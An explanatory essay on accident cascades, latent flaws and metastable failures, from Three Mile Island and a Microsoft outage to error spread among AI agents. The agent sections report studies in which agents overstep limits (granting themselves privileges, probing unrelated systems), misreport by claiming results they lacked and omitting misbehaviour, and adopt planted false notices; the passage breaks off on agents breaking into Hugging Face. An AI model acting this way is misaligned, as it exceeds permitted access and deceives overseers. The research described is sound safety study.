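# Accident cascades and slow discovery of flaws in complex AI systems

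## What accident cascades and hidden flaws are

An accident cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes others, so that the total harm far exceeds that of the first. Engineers and sociologists have studied such sequences since the late 1970s, mostly in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical plants, and researchers have more recently applied their ideas to artificial intelligence. A related problem is the hidden flaw, a defect that can go unnoticed in a working system for months or years before something reveals it.

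Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) treat the two problems together in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They cover malicious use of AI, competitive races to build it, "rogue" AI systems that escape control, and "organizational risks", meaning accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations developing it. They argue that people who run complex systems cannot eliminate every accident, so they should concentrate on keeping accidents from cascading into catastrophes. They say sudden developments make accidents harder to avoid, because AI models can acquire abilities during training that their developers neither planned nor predicted. They also say severe flaws often take years to find, as happened with asbestos and with Heartbleed, a security flaw in widely used encryption software.

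The evidence offered for accident cascades and hidden flaws is mostly historical examples. These show that such things happen, but we can learn little from them about how often, since nobody keeps a list of the substances and programs that people correctly thought were safe.

### One invented deployment

Suppose an online shop uses two AI models to handle refunds. A drafting model reads the customer's complaint and the order, then writes a proposed refund with a short summary. An approving model checks the draft against the shop's rules, and payment software sends the money within seconds. The "AI system" here is the models, the software around them and the staff who run it.

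The drafting model goes live on 1 March with a defect. It misreads prices written the European way, with a comma for the decimal point, so 49,90 becomes 4,990. American orders contain no such prices, so the defect has no effect. This is a latent flaw, a defect that does no visible harm until particular conditions arise. On 1 September the shop starts selling in Germany. That is the trigger, the event or combination of conditions that turns a latent flaw into a failure. A customer in Cologne returns a lamp that cost €49.90, the drafting model proposes a refund of €4,990, and the approving model accepts it. That model compares the refund with the price, but it takes the price from the drafting model's summary, which contains the same error.

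The shop has now had an accident, an unintended event that does harm. If the bank had blocked a large mistaken payment, that would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The shop could absorb one overpaid refund for a lamp, but it also feeds approved refunds back to the drafting model as examples. The inflated German refunds therefore push up the model's drafts for American customers, whose prices it had handled correctly for months. The accident becomes a cascade as these errors spread, and by the next evening the refund account is empty and payments that the shop really owes start to bounce.

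On 3 September a bookkeeper traces the trouble to the comma. The discovery delay, the time between a flaw entering a system and someone recognising it, is six months and two days, and the accounts showed no sign of the flaw until the last two days. Real cases can be similar. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that Microsoft's worldwide outage of 12 November 2026 came from a bug that had run for more than three months before heavier traffic and reduced server capacity triggered it.

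### Three Mile Island

The theory that writers on AI accidents borrow most often began with an accident at a nuclear reactor. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so when they lost their water supply, the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and within eight seconds the reactor shut itself down. Up to this point the safety systems had worked as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, at first about 6 percent as much as in operation, and water has to keep carrying that heat away.

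The relief valve should have closed again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out through it. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, because it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The plant also had no instrument for measuring the water level over the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising, partly because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank.

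The operators had been trained to avoid a completely full pressurizer, so when emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the system, they cut the flow to less than 100. Later the main circulation pumps started to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators switched them off. More than 100 alarms had sounded in the early stages, and there was no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve. By then the core was overheating, and part of it melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the release of radioactivity as small, with no detectable effects on health.

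The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that deficient training and wrong decisions had turned "what should have been a minor incident" into an accident. It found that the core would have survived, even with a stuck valve, if the emergency water had been left running. The Commission also criticised the control room, the written procedures and the neglect of earlier warnings.

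Charles Perrow, a sociologist, explained the accident differently. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* counts four failures at the start of the accident, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have coped with any one of them alone, but not with all four interacting, and their errors came from following their training. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over the remedy. In the first, better training and instruments would have prevented this accident, whereas Perrow expected the next one to come from some other combination of failures that nobody had thought of.

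Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the accident with a different detail, a maintenance tag that covered an indicator light for a closed valve on an emergency water line. This memorable detail is probably the wrong one to base an argument on. Operators found and opened the closed valves after eight minutes, and the delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The stuck relief valve and its misleading light caused the damage.

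### Complexity and coupling

Perrow found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, so he tried to provide one in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The book places every technology on two scales.

One scale is interactive complexity, the degree to which a system's parts affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Complex systems have feedback loops, parts that serve several functions at once, and instruments that give only indirect information about the system's internal state. "Linear" systems, such as assembly lines, are at the other end of the scale. A fault in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

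The other scale is tight coupling, which means a system has so little slack that a change in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. The steps in a tightly coupled system must happen in a fixed order and without delay, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers thought to include.

Perrow's examples show that complexity and coupling are independent. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so the cause of a failure is easy to understand, but nobody can stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its parts affect one another in unplanned ways, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can retract a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, which is dangerous because trouble spreads before the people in charge understand what is happening. In the refund shop, the complexity comes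 from the approving model's hidden dependence on the drafting model's summary, and the coupling is tight because the payment leaves seconds later. If large refunds waited a day, the comma would still be a flaw, but the bookkeeper would have a chance to catch it.

The combination is also hard to manage, and Perrow thought this problem had no clean solution. Unexpected interactions call for decisions by the people closest to the trouble, since only they can work out what is going on, but fast, rigid processes call for central control, since only people at the top can see the whole system. Adding safeguards does not necessarily help, because each new alarm or backup can interact with the other parts. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

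Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it arises from interactive complexity and tight coupling rather than from one broken part. "Normal" here means inherent in the system. Such accidents may be very rare, and most accidents are of the ordinary, preventable kind. Perrow did not consider Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle disaster or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India truly normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the dispute over whether good organisations can avoid normal accidents too.

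Perrow later tempered his pessimism. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster, because other necessary conditions were missing, such as the wind or a sleeping population nearby. The computer failures caused by date errors at the turn of the year 2000 also stayed isolated, though many people had feared they would bring down one system after another. Repairs made beforehand had helped a great deal, but Perrow also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory applied best to single, hard-wired systems such as a plant or an aircraft.

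### How well the theory fits AI

In an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI, the legal scholar Maas (2018) argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI systems are both complex and tightly coupled, possibly more so than nuclear power. Complexity is easier to show than tight coupling, because nobody can inspect a neural network and tell what it will do with every new input, and no set of tests covers every situation it will meet. Maas infers that operators of an opaque system may not recognise near misses, and so lose a usual way of learning before a serious accident.

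Maas points to speed as a source of tight coupling. AI systems in financial trading, in cyberspace or on a battlefield can act so fast that a human supervisor may be unable to stop an error in time. Automatic monitors and fail-safes have drawbacks as well as benefits, for the reason Perrow gave. They also encourage people to trust the machine too much, and operators who are nominally in control can end up approving whatever it proposes. Maas's example is the 2003 war in Iraq, when Patriot air-defence systems shot down friendly aircraft after their means of telling friend from foe had failed.

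Maas allows for exceptions. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be badly biased, but courts and prisons act on its output slowly, and this slack leaves time for someone to find the error.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) reached a different conclusion from Maas about coupling. They classed the AI of their day as complex but loosely coupled, reasoning that few systems connected one model to another, and expected future AI to become tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. Like Perrow's own chart, this classification rests on judgement rather than measurement. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Maas was considering AI connected to markets and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues were mainly considering models connected to other models. Coupling depends more on how a model is deployed than on the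 model itself. A language model is loosely coupled when it answers a student's question about the French Revolution, but the same model is tightly coupled when its output moves money. Bianchi and colleagues mention children who ordered toys through a voice assistant without their parents knowing, which required only a link to a credit card.

Their remark that few models are connected is now dated. Developers build AI agents (models that complete tasks by taking a series of actions with tools) and have them work with other agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes many ways such groups of agents could fail as a whole, including in electricity grids and social welfare. These scenarios are evidence about what could happen, not how likely it is.

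Bianchi and colleagues add two dimensions to Perrow's scheme for features of AI that it fits poorly. The first is availability. Few organisations can build a reactor, but anyone with modest hardware can run many AI models, so failures might occur in places all over the world. The second is incompleteness. When a power plant doesn't work, something has broken, but an AI model makes errors as part of its ordinary operation because it is accurate only up to some level.

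Safeguards that miss some errors even when working normally can let through far more failures than safeguards that only rarely break. Take two safeguards in a plant that each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years. Suppose instead that a shop uses one model to draft refunds and another to approve them. The first gets one refund in 100 wrong, and the second misses one wrong draft in 20. At 10,000 refunds a day, 100 drafts are wrong and five wrong refunds go out every day. When small failures are this common, it matters a great deal whether they spread. This is a better argument for Hendrycks and colleagues' advice about cascades than the reactor history is.

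Greater accuracy solves only part of the problem. Halving the drafting model's error rate would halve the number of bad refunds, but the approving model would still take its prices from the drafting model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the engineering discipline of systems safety to AI, argues more generally that work on AI often confuses safety with better functioning. In systems safety, an accident comes from a combination of contributing causes, and describing it as a simple chain in which each failure causes the next can be misleading.

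Perrow's work has almost no counterpart to the claim about sudden developments. A reactor may wear out or surprise its operators, but it does not gain new abilities between inspections. The shop's drafting model, however, might be replaced overnight by a newer version that reads the comma correctly and can, for the first time, issue refunds without approval.

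## How a small failure grows into a large one

The refund shop sends out five wrong refunds on an ordinary day. It feeds approved refunds back to the drafting model as examples, so a wrong refund can lead to others, and those to more. If each wrong refund only cost the shop money, the damage would stay at five refunds. Failures can also grow without any error being copied, when working parts take over the load of broken ones and then break themselves. Some breakdowns create a loop that keeps them going after the original cause has gone.

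### Failures that cause more failures

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. A similar number, R, can describe an accident cascade. It is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

If each failure causes R more on average, the expected total from one initial failure is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. When R is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum has a finite value, T. The first failure counts as one, and each of the R failures it causes starts a cascade with the same expected total, so T = 1 + R × T, which gives T = 1/(1 − R).

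| R | Expected total from one failure | Wrong refunds a day if five start cascades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 500 |

The average total number of failures rises steeply as R approaches 1. Lowering R from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the total from 2 to about 1.7, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.89 cuts the total from 100 to about 9.

R depends on how many parts a failure reaches and how likely each of them is to fail as a result. If ten other programs read each program's output, and each reader has a 5 percent chance of failing when that output is wrong, R is 0.5. If twenty programs read each output, R is 1 and the expected total number of failures has no limit, even though every program is as reliable as before.

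When R is above 1, each round of failures is on average larger than the last. If R is 2, one failure leads to about 1,000 in the tenth round and about a million in the twentieth. This growth must eventually stop, either because no parts are left to fail or because someone steps in. In the refund shop, it stopped when the account was empty.

These are averages, and a typical cascade looks quite different. If each failure has a 45 percent chance of causing two more and otherwise causes none, R is 0.9 and the average cascade contains ten failures, yet 55 percent of cascades end with the first failure. If the chance is 60 percent instead, R is 1.2 and a cascade can grow without limit, but two thirds of cascades still die out, after five failures on average. The chance that five incidents in a row all die out in this system is about one in eight. A short record of small incidents is therefore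 weak evidence that R is below 1.

### Load that moves to the surviving parts

So far we have assumed that each failure has the same chance of causing another. But when parts share work, later failures can do more damage than earlier ones.

Suppose ten servers share 800 units of work equally, so that each carries 80. The manufacturer says each can handle 100. The operators conclude that they could lose two servers, since the other eight would carry exactly 100 each. But all ten servers have a defect that makes them freeze above 85. At 80 units the defect has no effect, so it could stay unnoticed for years.

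Then one server's power supply breaks. The load balancer, the software that divides up the work, spreads the 800 units over the nine remaining servers. Each now carries 88.9 units, which is more than 85, so all nine will freeze. If they freeze one at a time, the load on each survivor rises to 100, then 114, then 133, and so on until the last server has to carry all 800. The power fault did not spread to the other servers, and the load balancer worked as its designers intended.

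The number of servers the system needs is the total work divided by the load at which each one fails, rounded up. Here 800/85 is 9.4, so the system needs all ten. At 700 units it would need nine and could survive losing one, and at 500 units, perhaps in the middle of the night, it could survive losing four. The same defect and broken power supply can therefore bring down the whole system at noon but do no harm at night.

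Very little extra work causes the collapse. Nine servers can carry 765 units between them without any server going above 85. If the load balancer had turned away the other 35 units, about 4 percent of the work, the servers would have handled the rest for the shop or bank that relied on them.

### Failures that outlast their cause

An overloaded system sometimes stays down even after the load drops. Engineers call this a metastable failure, a breakdown that keeps itself going after its original trigger has gone. The standard example is a retry storm, in which users' devices keep repeating requests that have received no answer.

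*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a single server that can handle an average of ten requests a second. Devices send it 9.5 new requests a second. A device that gets no answer within nine seconds sends its request again, up to three times. This works well until 200 seconds into the simulation, when new requests jump to 20 a second for 200 seconds before falling back to 9.5.

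During the surge, ten more requests arrive each second than the server can handle, so within about nine seconds there are 90 in the queue. A request that joins behind 90 others waits about nine seconds, and by then the device has sent a copy, which joins the queue too. The server still spends a tenth of a second answering the original, but the answer comes too late to be useful.

When the surge ends, devices again make 9.5 new requests a second, which the server could easily handle on their own. But if every attempt times out, each request arrives four times, for a total of up to 38 a second. The long queue delays answers, so devices send more copies, which keep the queue long even without the surge. In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

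Without retries, the same server would recover by itself. It would complete ten requests a second while 9.5 arrived, so a queue of 100 would clear in about 200 seconds. Alvaro and colleagues also found that the system recovered quickly if they limited new requests to eight a second. This small cut works even though retries can increase the load fourfold, because each request answered in time produces no more copies. Engineers can reduce the load automatically with a circuit breaker, software that stops sending requests to a failing service.

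In the model, the expected time for a full queue to return to normal rises sharply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests. The extra capacity mostly lets requests wait until they are useless. In other cases, slack often does give people time to step in, as Perrow's account of coupling suggests.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask why parts that each behave sensibly alone can fail together. Their example server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30, and the software that sends the requests repeats any unanswered one every four steps. A mild surge causes only a brief disruption, but a severe enough surge leaves a backlog that grows without limit. Repeating unanswered requests and answering whatever arrives are both reasonable, but the repeats add to the server's load, and the server wastes capacity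 answering copies of requests it has already dealt with.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this circular arrangement a "metastable fault". It is a latent flaw because it exists before anything goes wrong, but an engineer could not find it by inspecting the server or the sending software separately. This is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident.

They also criticise the usual remedy of turning requests away, because they trace the failure to scheduling, meaning when the software repeats a request and which requests the server handles first. In their model, the failure disappears if the software waits longer after each failed attempt. It can also disappear if the server handles original requests before repeated ones, which avoids the extra waiting. Limiting the number of retries does not remove the danger, and the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, which allowed only three, supports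 this. The two papers disagree less about remedies than they seem to, because turning requests away can end a retry storm that is already under way, while changing the order of work can prevent one.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022), a study of real cloud outages, sorts metastable failures into four classes, according to whether the trigger and the loop that follows each add load or remove capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this describes symptoms, and that in a retry storm the loop adds load and removes capacity at once. The scheme also fits some failures badly, such as an incident they analyse at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the failure showed up as an oscillation rather than a steady overload.

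Alvaro and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon's cloud business, describe metastable failures as rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. This may be partly because failures that clear up within a minute seldom make the news.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, a flaw in ordinary server software, not in an AI system, cut off Outlook email around the world. The outage is useful here because Microsoft and outside observers have documented its mechanics well, and because AI services run on similar infrastructure, with many servers sharing the load behind a common entry point. The outage also disrupted Microsoft's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot (Microsoft, 2026).

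The defect dated from July, when Microsoft began installing a Windows fix on its gateway servers, which pass users' connections on to Exchange Online, its email service, and to many of its other services. Under heavy load, the fix caused "lock contention", in which tasks pile up waiting for a lock that lets only one of them use a shared resource at a time. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the pile-up exhausted a server's processor and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker ones.

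Three ordinary conditions then coincided. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the gateway that Exchange used (Mercer, 2026, *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive*). Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was out of service, which would have raised the load on the remaining servers by about 16 percent if they shared it equally. Business hours in North America also brought the day's peak traffic.

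Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to a separate problem from the day before, but in its final report it attributed it to planned maintenance. It also judges in the final report that the three conditions together were within normal limits and would not have caused any disruption without the defect. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but it describes the same situation as the ten servers. The system had enough spare capacity on paper, but a hidden defect had lowered the load at which its servers failed.

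When a gateway server froze, automatic traffic management sent its work to healthy servers, and those froze too. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the servers became unresponsive in under two hours. With 80 percent down, each remaining server would have had five times its normal load if those servers had taken on all the work.

Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) traces the collapse from outside Microsoft, using data that Infoblox's subsidiary Kentik collects from broadband providers. Traffic to Exchange fell first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 to 17:34 UTC. It fell across most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes, and in London, Brazil and India by 17:52. An hour into the collapse, total Exchange traffic was down 84 percent. Microsoft partitions its network to keep a failure in one region from spreading, but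 this one spread anyway, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* points out that Microsoft's network stayed reachable throughout, unlike Facebook's in its October 2021 outage. Devices could reach Microsoft but mostly got no answer, so they kept trying. According to Infoblox, connection attempts rose as much as 68 percent above the expected level, while responses fell about 73 percent below it. The rise in attempts was far smaller than the fourfold increase that retries can cause in the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, but the gateway had already lost most of its servers.

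Waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. In the ten-server example, a single restarted server would receive all 800 units and freeze immediately. Microsoft's automatic recovery could not handle a failure this broad, and its usual tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write an update that restored the old code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, first in Asia-Pacific and then in Europe, often updating half or more of a region's infrastructure at a time.

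Infoblox calls the outage a metastable failure, and there is good evidence for this. Teams soon moved off the failing gateway, and its traffic kept to a normal daily pattern. The American peak passed, and connection attempts eased overnight. Exchange stayed down after two of the three conditions that triggered the outage had gone. The third, the defect, remained and made every restarted server easier to overwhelm. Once the update took effect, service recovered, even though connection attempts jumped again as waiting devices reconnected. Retries clearly prolonged the outage, but without the defect they might not have kept Exchange down all night.

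### When the outage started

Microsoft and Kentik give different times for the outage. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises the final report, Microsoft says the outage began at 16:20 UTC and ended at 16:10 the next day, 23 hours and 50 minutes later. In Kentik's data, it began at 17:35 and recovery started at about 11:20, nearly 18 hours later.

The 75 minutes between the two starting times probably separate the first failures from the general collapse. Microsoft counts from the first recorded impact on customers, and 365Fanatic notes that access could be partial or intermittent and that the severity varied by region and time. Kentik measures total traffic, in which a few frozen servers would hardly show. *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (EditorDavid, 2026) quotes a report that Microsoft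 first notified customers about 20 minutes after "widespread impact" began, which suggests that the impact was narrower at first.

This reconciliation is an inference, but the other times are consistent with it. Microsoft says that Teams traffic moved about 15 hours before the outage, which is correct if the outage began at 16:20 but off by more than an hour if it began at 17:35. If the gateway reached its lowest point within two hours of 16:20, the collapse Kentik reported falls inside that period. Shifting load can also produce a slow start followed by a sudden collapse. With 700 units of work, the ten servers would absorb the loss of one, but the loss of a second would bring down the rest.

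The two end times are easier to explain. Traffic began to recover at 11:20, and Microsoft considered the impact over at 16:10. Webmail was back to normal worldwide at 14:17. Individual customers' experiences also varied. Tony Redmond, in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026), also describes an outage of nearly 18 hours, but this matches Kentik's figure only by coincidence, because he counts from 16:20 to about 10:00, when his own email began to arrive.

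### What the simple models leave out

Real servers differ, and the differences can determine how far a cascade spreads. If only two of the ten servers had the defect, losing one of them would overload the other, and the cascade would stop there, with eight sound servers carrying 100 units each. With three defective servers, the seven sound ones would have to carry 114 each and would fail as well. Microsoft's newer gateway servers were more vulnerable than its older ones, and recovery also varied by location. Gävle in Sweden and Vienna picked up some traffic within hours, while Tokyo, Sydney and Pune partly recovered overnight. Most other places stayed down until the update arrived.

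The ten servers also have nowhere else to send their work. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch from the failing gateway to another, but Exchange was too large to move. The same server failure therefore affected these services very differently, and neither R nor the average load per server would have predicted which ones could escape it.

These models also leave out what people do during a failure. In a real outage, engineers change the load, the software and the order in which servers return, so R is not a fixed property of the system. They can lower it, as Microsoft's engineers eventually did, or raise it. The operators at Three Mile Island made a small failure much larger when they cut the flow of emergency water. Users also change the load, for example when they go to bed.

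More detailed models have to simplify too. Alvaro and colleagues reduce a server to two numbers, the requests in its queue and the requests waiting for a retry. To match their full simulation, they had to adjust the timeout from nine seconds to 10.54 and the arrival rate from 9.5 requests a second to 9.43. They report that models with three servers or fewer still reproduce many of the metastable failures they have examined at a large cloud company, and that the models helped them find such problems within hours rather than weeks. The models are therefore good for finding out whether a system could get stuck. Predicting how long a particular outage will last is harder, because that depends on details the models leave out.

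The arithmetic also ignores differences between kinds of failure. The Microsoft outage delayed email and, according to the report that EditorDavid quotes, weakened the software that protects users from malicious messages. A tool that removes dangerous emails after delivery fell behind because it could not get up-to-date threat information. Another tool checks links before users open them, and when it could not complete the check, some users saw an option to skip it.

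## How errors spread between AI agents

AI agents tend to fail differently from servers. When a server freezes, it stops answering and its work shifts to the other servers. An AI agent that meets an obstacle usually keeps going and looks for a way around it. In doing so, it may take an unsafe action or hand over a wrong result that looks finished, and other agents may then build on that result.

### One agent and a missing file

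Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, measured how agents respond to ordinary errors when nobody is attacking them. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a researcher's website, in a software environment that could imitate seven kinds of error. These included a missing file, a file the agent lacked permission to open, a missing web page, and a site that temporarily refused further requests. The researchers also ran the same jobs without errors.

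They call unsafe behaviour that follows such an error an "accidental meltdown". Of the 2,000 runs with errors, 1,297 (64.9 percent) contained at least one such behaviour of medium or high severity, and these runs contained two on average. Agents searched parts of the computer unrelated to the job, gave themselves extra privileges, tried to contact strangers and reported results they did not have. They mentioned only about half of these behaviours in their final reports to the user.

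The same counting method found one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones in 406 successful runs without errors. The tendency is therefore a latent flaw with a very common trigger. An agent could pass many tests in which every file is in place, then misbehave the first time one is missing.

The 64.9 percent figure depends heavily on the mix of errors tested, so it is not a rate for everyday use. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the researchers counted 53 cases of agents searching beyond the task in 72 runs with a missing local file, but only six unsafe behaviours of any kind in 72 runs with a missing software package. More than half of the GPT-5 runs with errors involved a missing web page. The grading was also uncertain, because an AI model did it. Human experts agreed with the model on the kind of behaviour 96.5 percent of the time, but when a second model regraded 150 runs that the first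 had marked as meltdowns, it found meltdowns in only 82 percent of them. That would put the overall rate closer to 53 percent, though the second model might also have found meltdowns that the first missed.

During a trial run before the study began, the researchers asked an agent to open a text file on a researcher's website, but the file did not exist. The agent guessed at other addresses, found the researcher's public code collections and read every text file in them. One file held a well-known AI safety test, which includes requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. OpenAI blocked the account and reported it to the billing contact, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security, though no one had intended harm.

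In another run, an agent could not find a dataset, so it fetched a page from a search site, treated the page's code as the data, and reported statistics about it as a successful analysis. A person who opened the file would probably see the mistake at once, but a second agent that received only the report would be much less likely to notice it.

### How a group comes to accept a false statement

In the refund shop, the approving model took the price from the drafting model's summary, so when the drafting model misread a comma, both had the wrong price. Larger groups of agents have more steps where one agent relies on another's account. For example, one agent states something false, another repeats it in a summary, and a third finds it in two places and treats it as confirmed. A fourth then acts on the statement, although no agent has checked it.

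Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tried to measure how errors spread between agents. They planted an outdated but plausible notice about a data source in the instructions of the first agent in a group, then counted how many agents adopted it, meaning that their output repeated or relied on the notice without rejecting it. They tested six popular software frameworks for building groups of agents. In five, every agent adopted the notice, including in some groups that had a reviewer.

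The group's layout determined how fast the notice spread. In a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, it advanced one step at a time. In a star, where a supervisor directs several workers, it reached everyone almost at once after the supervisor adopted it. Where a false claim started mattered even more. One planted with the supervisor infected the whole group in both star frameworks tested, while one planted with a worker infected about 10 percent of the group in one framework and 16 percent in the other.

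Their mathematical model resembles those that epidemiologists use. In it, β is the chance that one agent's message leads a reader to adopt the claim, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. An agent that reads n others already repeating the claim has a 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ chance of adopting it. For groups in which the agents read one another freely, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. An agent in such a group has a 37 percent chance of adopting the claim after reading one agent that repeats it, and a 75 percent chance (1 − 0.63³) after reading three. The estimate of δ did not exceed 0.025 in any of the layouts, so agents rarely dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

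A claim held by very few agents will spread at first if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. When every agent reads every other, ρ is the number of others each one reads, so for five agents it is 4. With β at 0.37, β × ρ is then 1.48, so the claim would spread even if every agent forgot it after each round (δ = 1). The ratio of β × ρ to δ plays the same role as the reproduction number in other cascades.

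This test can mislead for a strictly one-way chain, such as the drafting and approving models in the shop. Any group without loops has a ρ of zero, so the formula predicts no growth. An error can still travel from one end of the chain to the other, which is enough to cause a wrong payment if the last agent sends the money.

The near-total spread in these experiments is partly due to where the researchers put the notice. Developers build agents to follow their instructions, so an agent that believes a notice in its instructions is partly doing its job. When the researchers instead inserted false claims as ordinary messages, agents seemed able to resist them, but much less so when the claims sounded official. In groups built with the framework LangChain, a bare false claim corrupted at most about 3 percent of final results, while a claim presented as company policy or as verified by an administrator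 corrupted 85 to 97 percent. Bare claims got through more often in groups built with another framework, MetaGPT, succeeding in 5 to 47 percent of cases depending on the type of task.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Their evidence is that corrections at the second step came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and corrections at the sixth step after an average of 3.9. This is nearly true by definition, because an error that lasts longer contaminates more rounds. It shows that late corrections leave more work to clean up, but not that agents become more resistant to correction.

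### When agents correct errors

Chains of agents can also reduce errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 experiments in which agents answered questions one after another. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing a new one. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, where 1 means it has no support in a list of reference facts. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

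Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the same chains. The drop is small, but it is odd that answers became slightly less accurate while containing fewer unsupported claims. Later agents may have deleted claims instead of correcting them. If an answer makes ten claims and four are unsupported, its share of unsupported claims is 40 percent. Deleting two of the unsupported claims lowers the share to 25 percent without adding any correct information. The score also counts a true claim as fully unsupported if nothing in the reference list resembles it, so an agent could improve its score by leaving out correct but unusual details.

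These results conflict less with the findings on planted notices than they appear to. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* were refining one another's answers to a question they could all see, and the errors arose while they were answering. Their chains also used three different models, which may have helped, since copies of one model tend to share errors. In the planted-notice experiments, the false statement came from a source with authority over the agents, and they had little reason to doubt it. A group seems to filter errors reasonably well when its members can judge a claim for themselves, but badly when the claim is presented as settled fact.

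In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (November 2026), Yu, Lu and colleagues asked whether testing each agent separately could predict how far an error would travel. They ran the same task twice, once with an added error and once without, and measured how much the error changed each agent's input and output. Then they multiplied these local effects along every path through the group and added up the results.

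Suppose an error of size 1 reaches a drafting agent that passes on 80 percent of it. Two reviewers read the draft and each pass on half of the error they receive, and a final agent passes on 60 percent of what each reviewer sends. Each reviewer's path adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the error in the final answer, for a total of 0.48. In this simplified version of their model, the second reviewer doubles the final error because both reviewers read the same faulty draft. A real final agent might notice that the reviewers disagree and go back to check. The model can't directly represent this, because its agents can shrink an error but one agent's correct message can't cancel another's wrong one.

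Even so, the predictions were fairly good. Across six arrangements of agents and three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen, the predicted ranking of set-ups by sensitivity to errors had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. But a rank correlation does not measure how often a system will fail, and Yu and colleagues say their scores are not probabilities of failure.

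They also used the model to choose which agent should receive extra documents from a search. This raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and increased the amount of text processed by 16 percent. The comparison groups received no extra documents, so some of the gain probably came from the documents themselves rather than from giving them to the right agent.

### The Hugging Face incident

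In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident began with impossible tasks.

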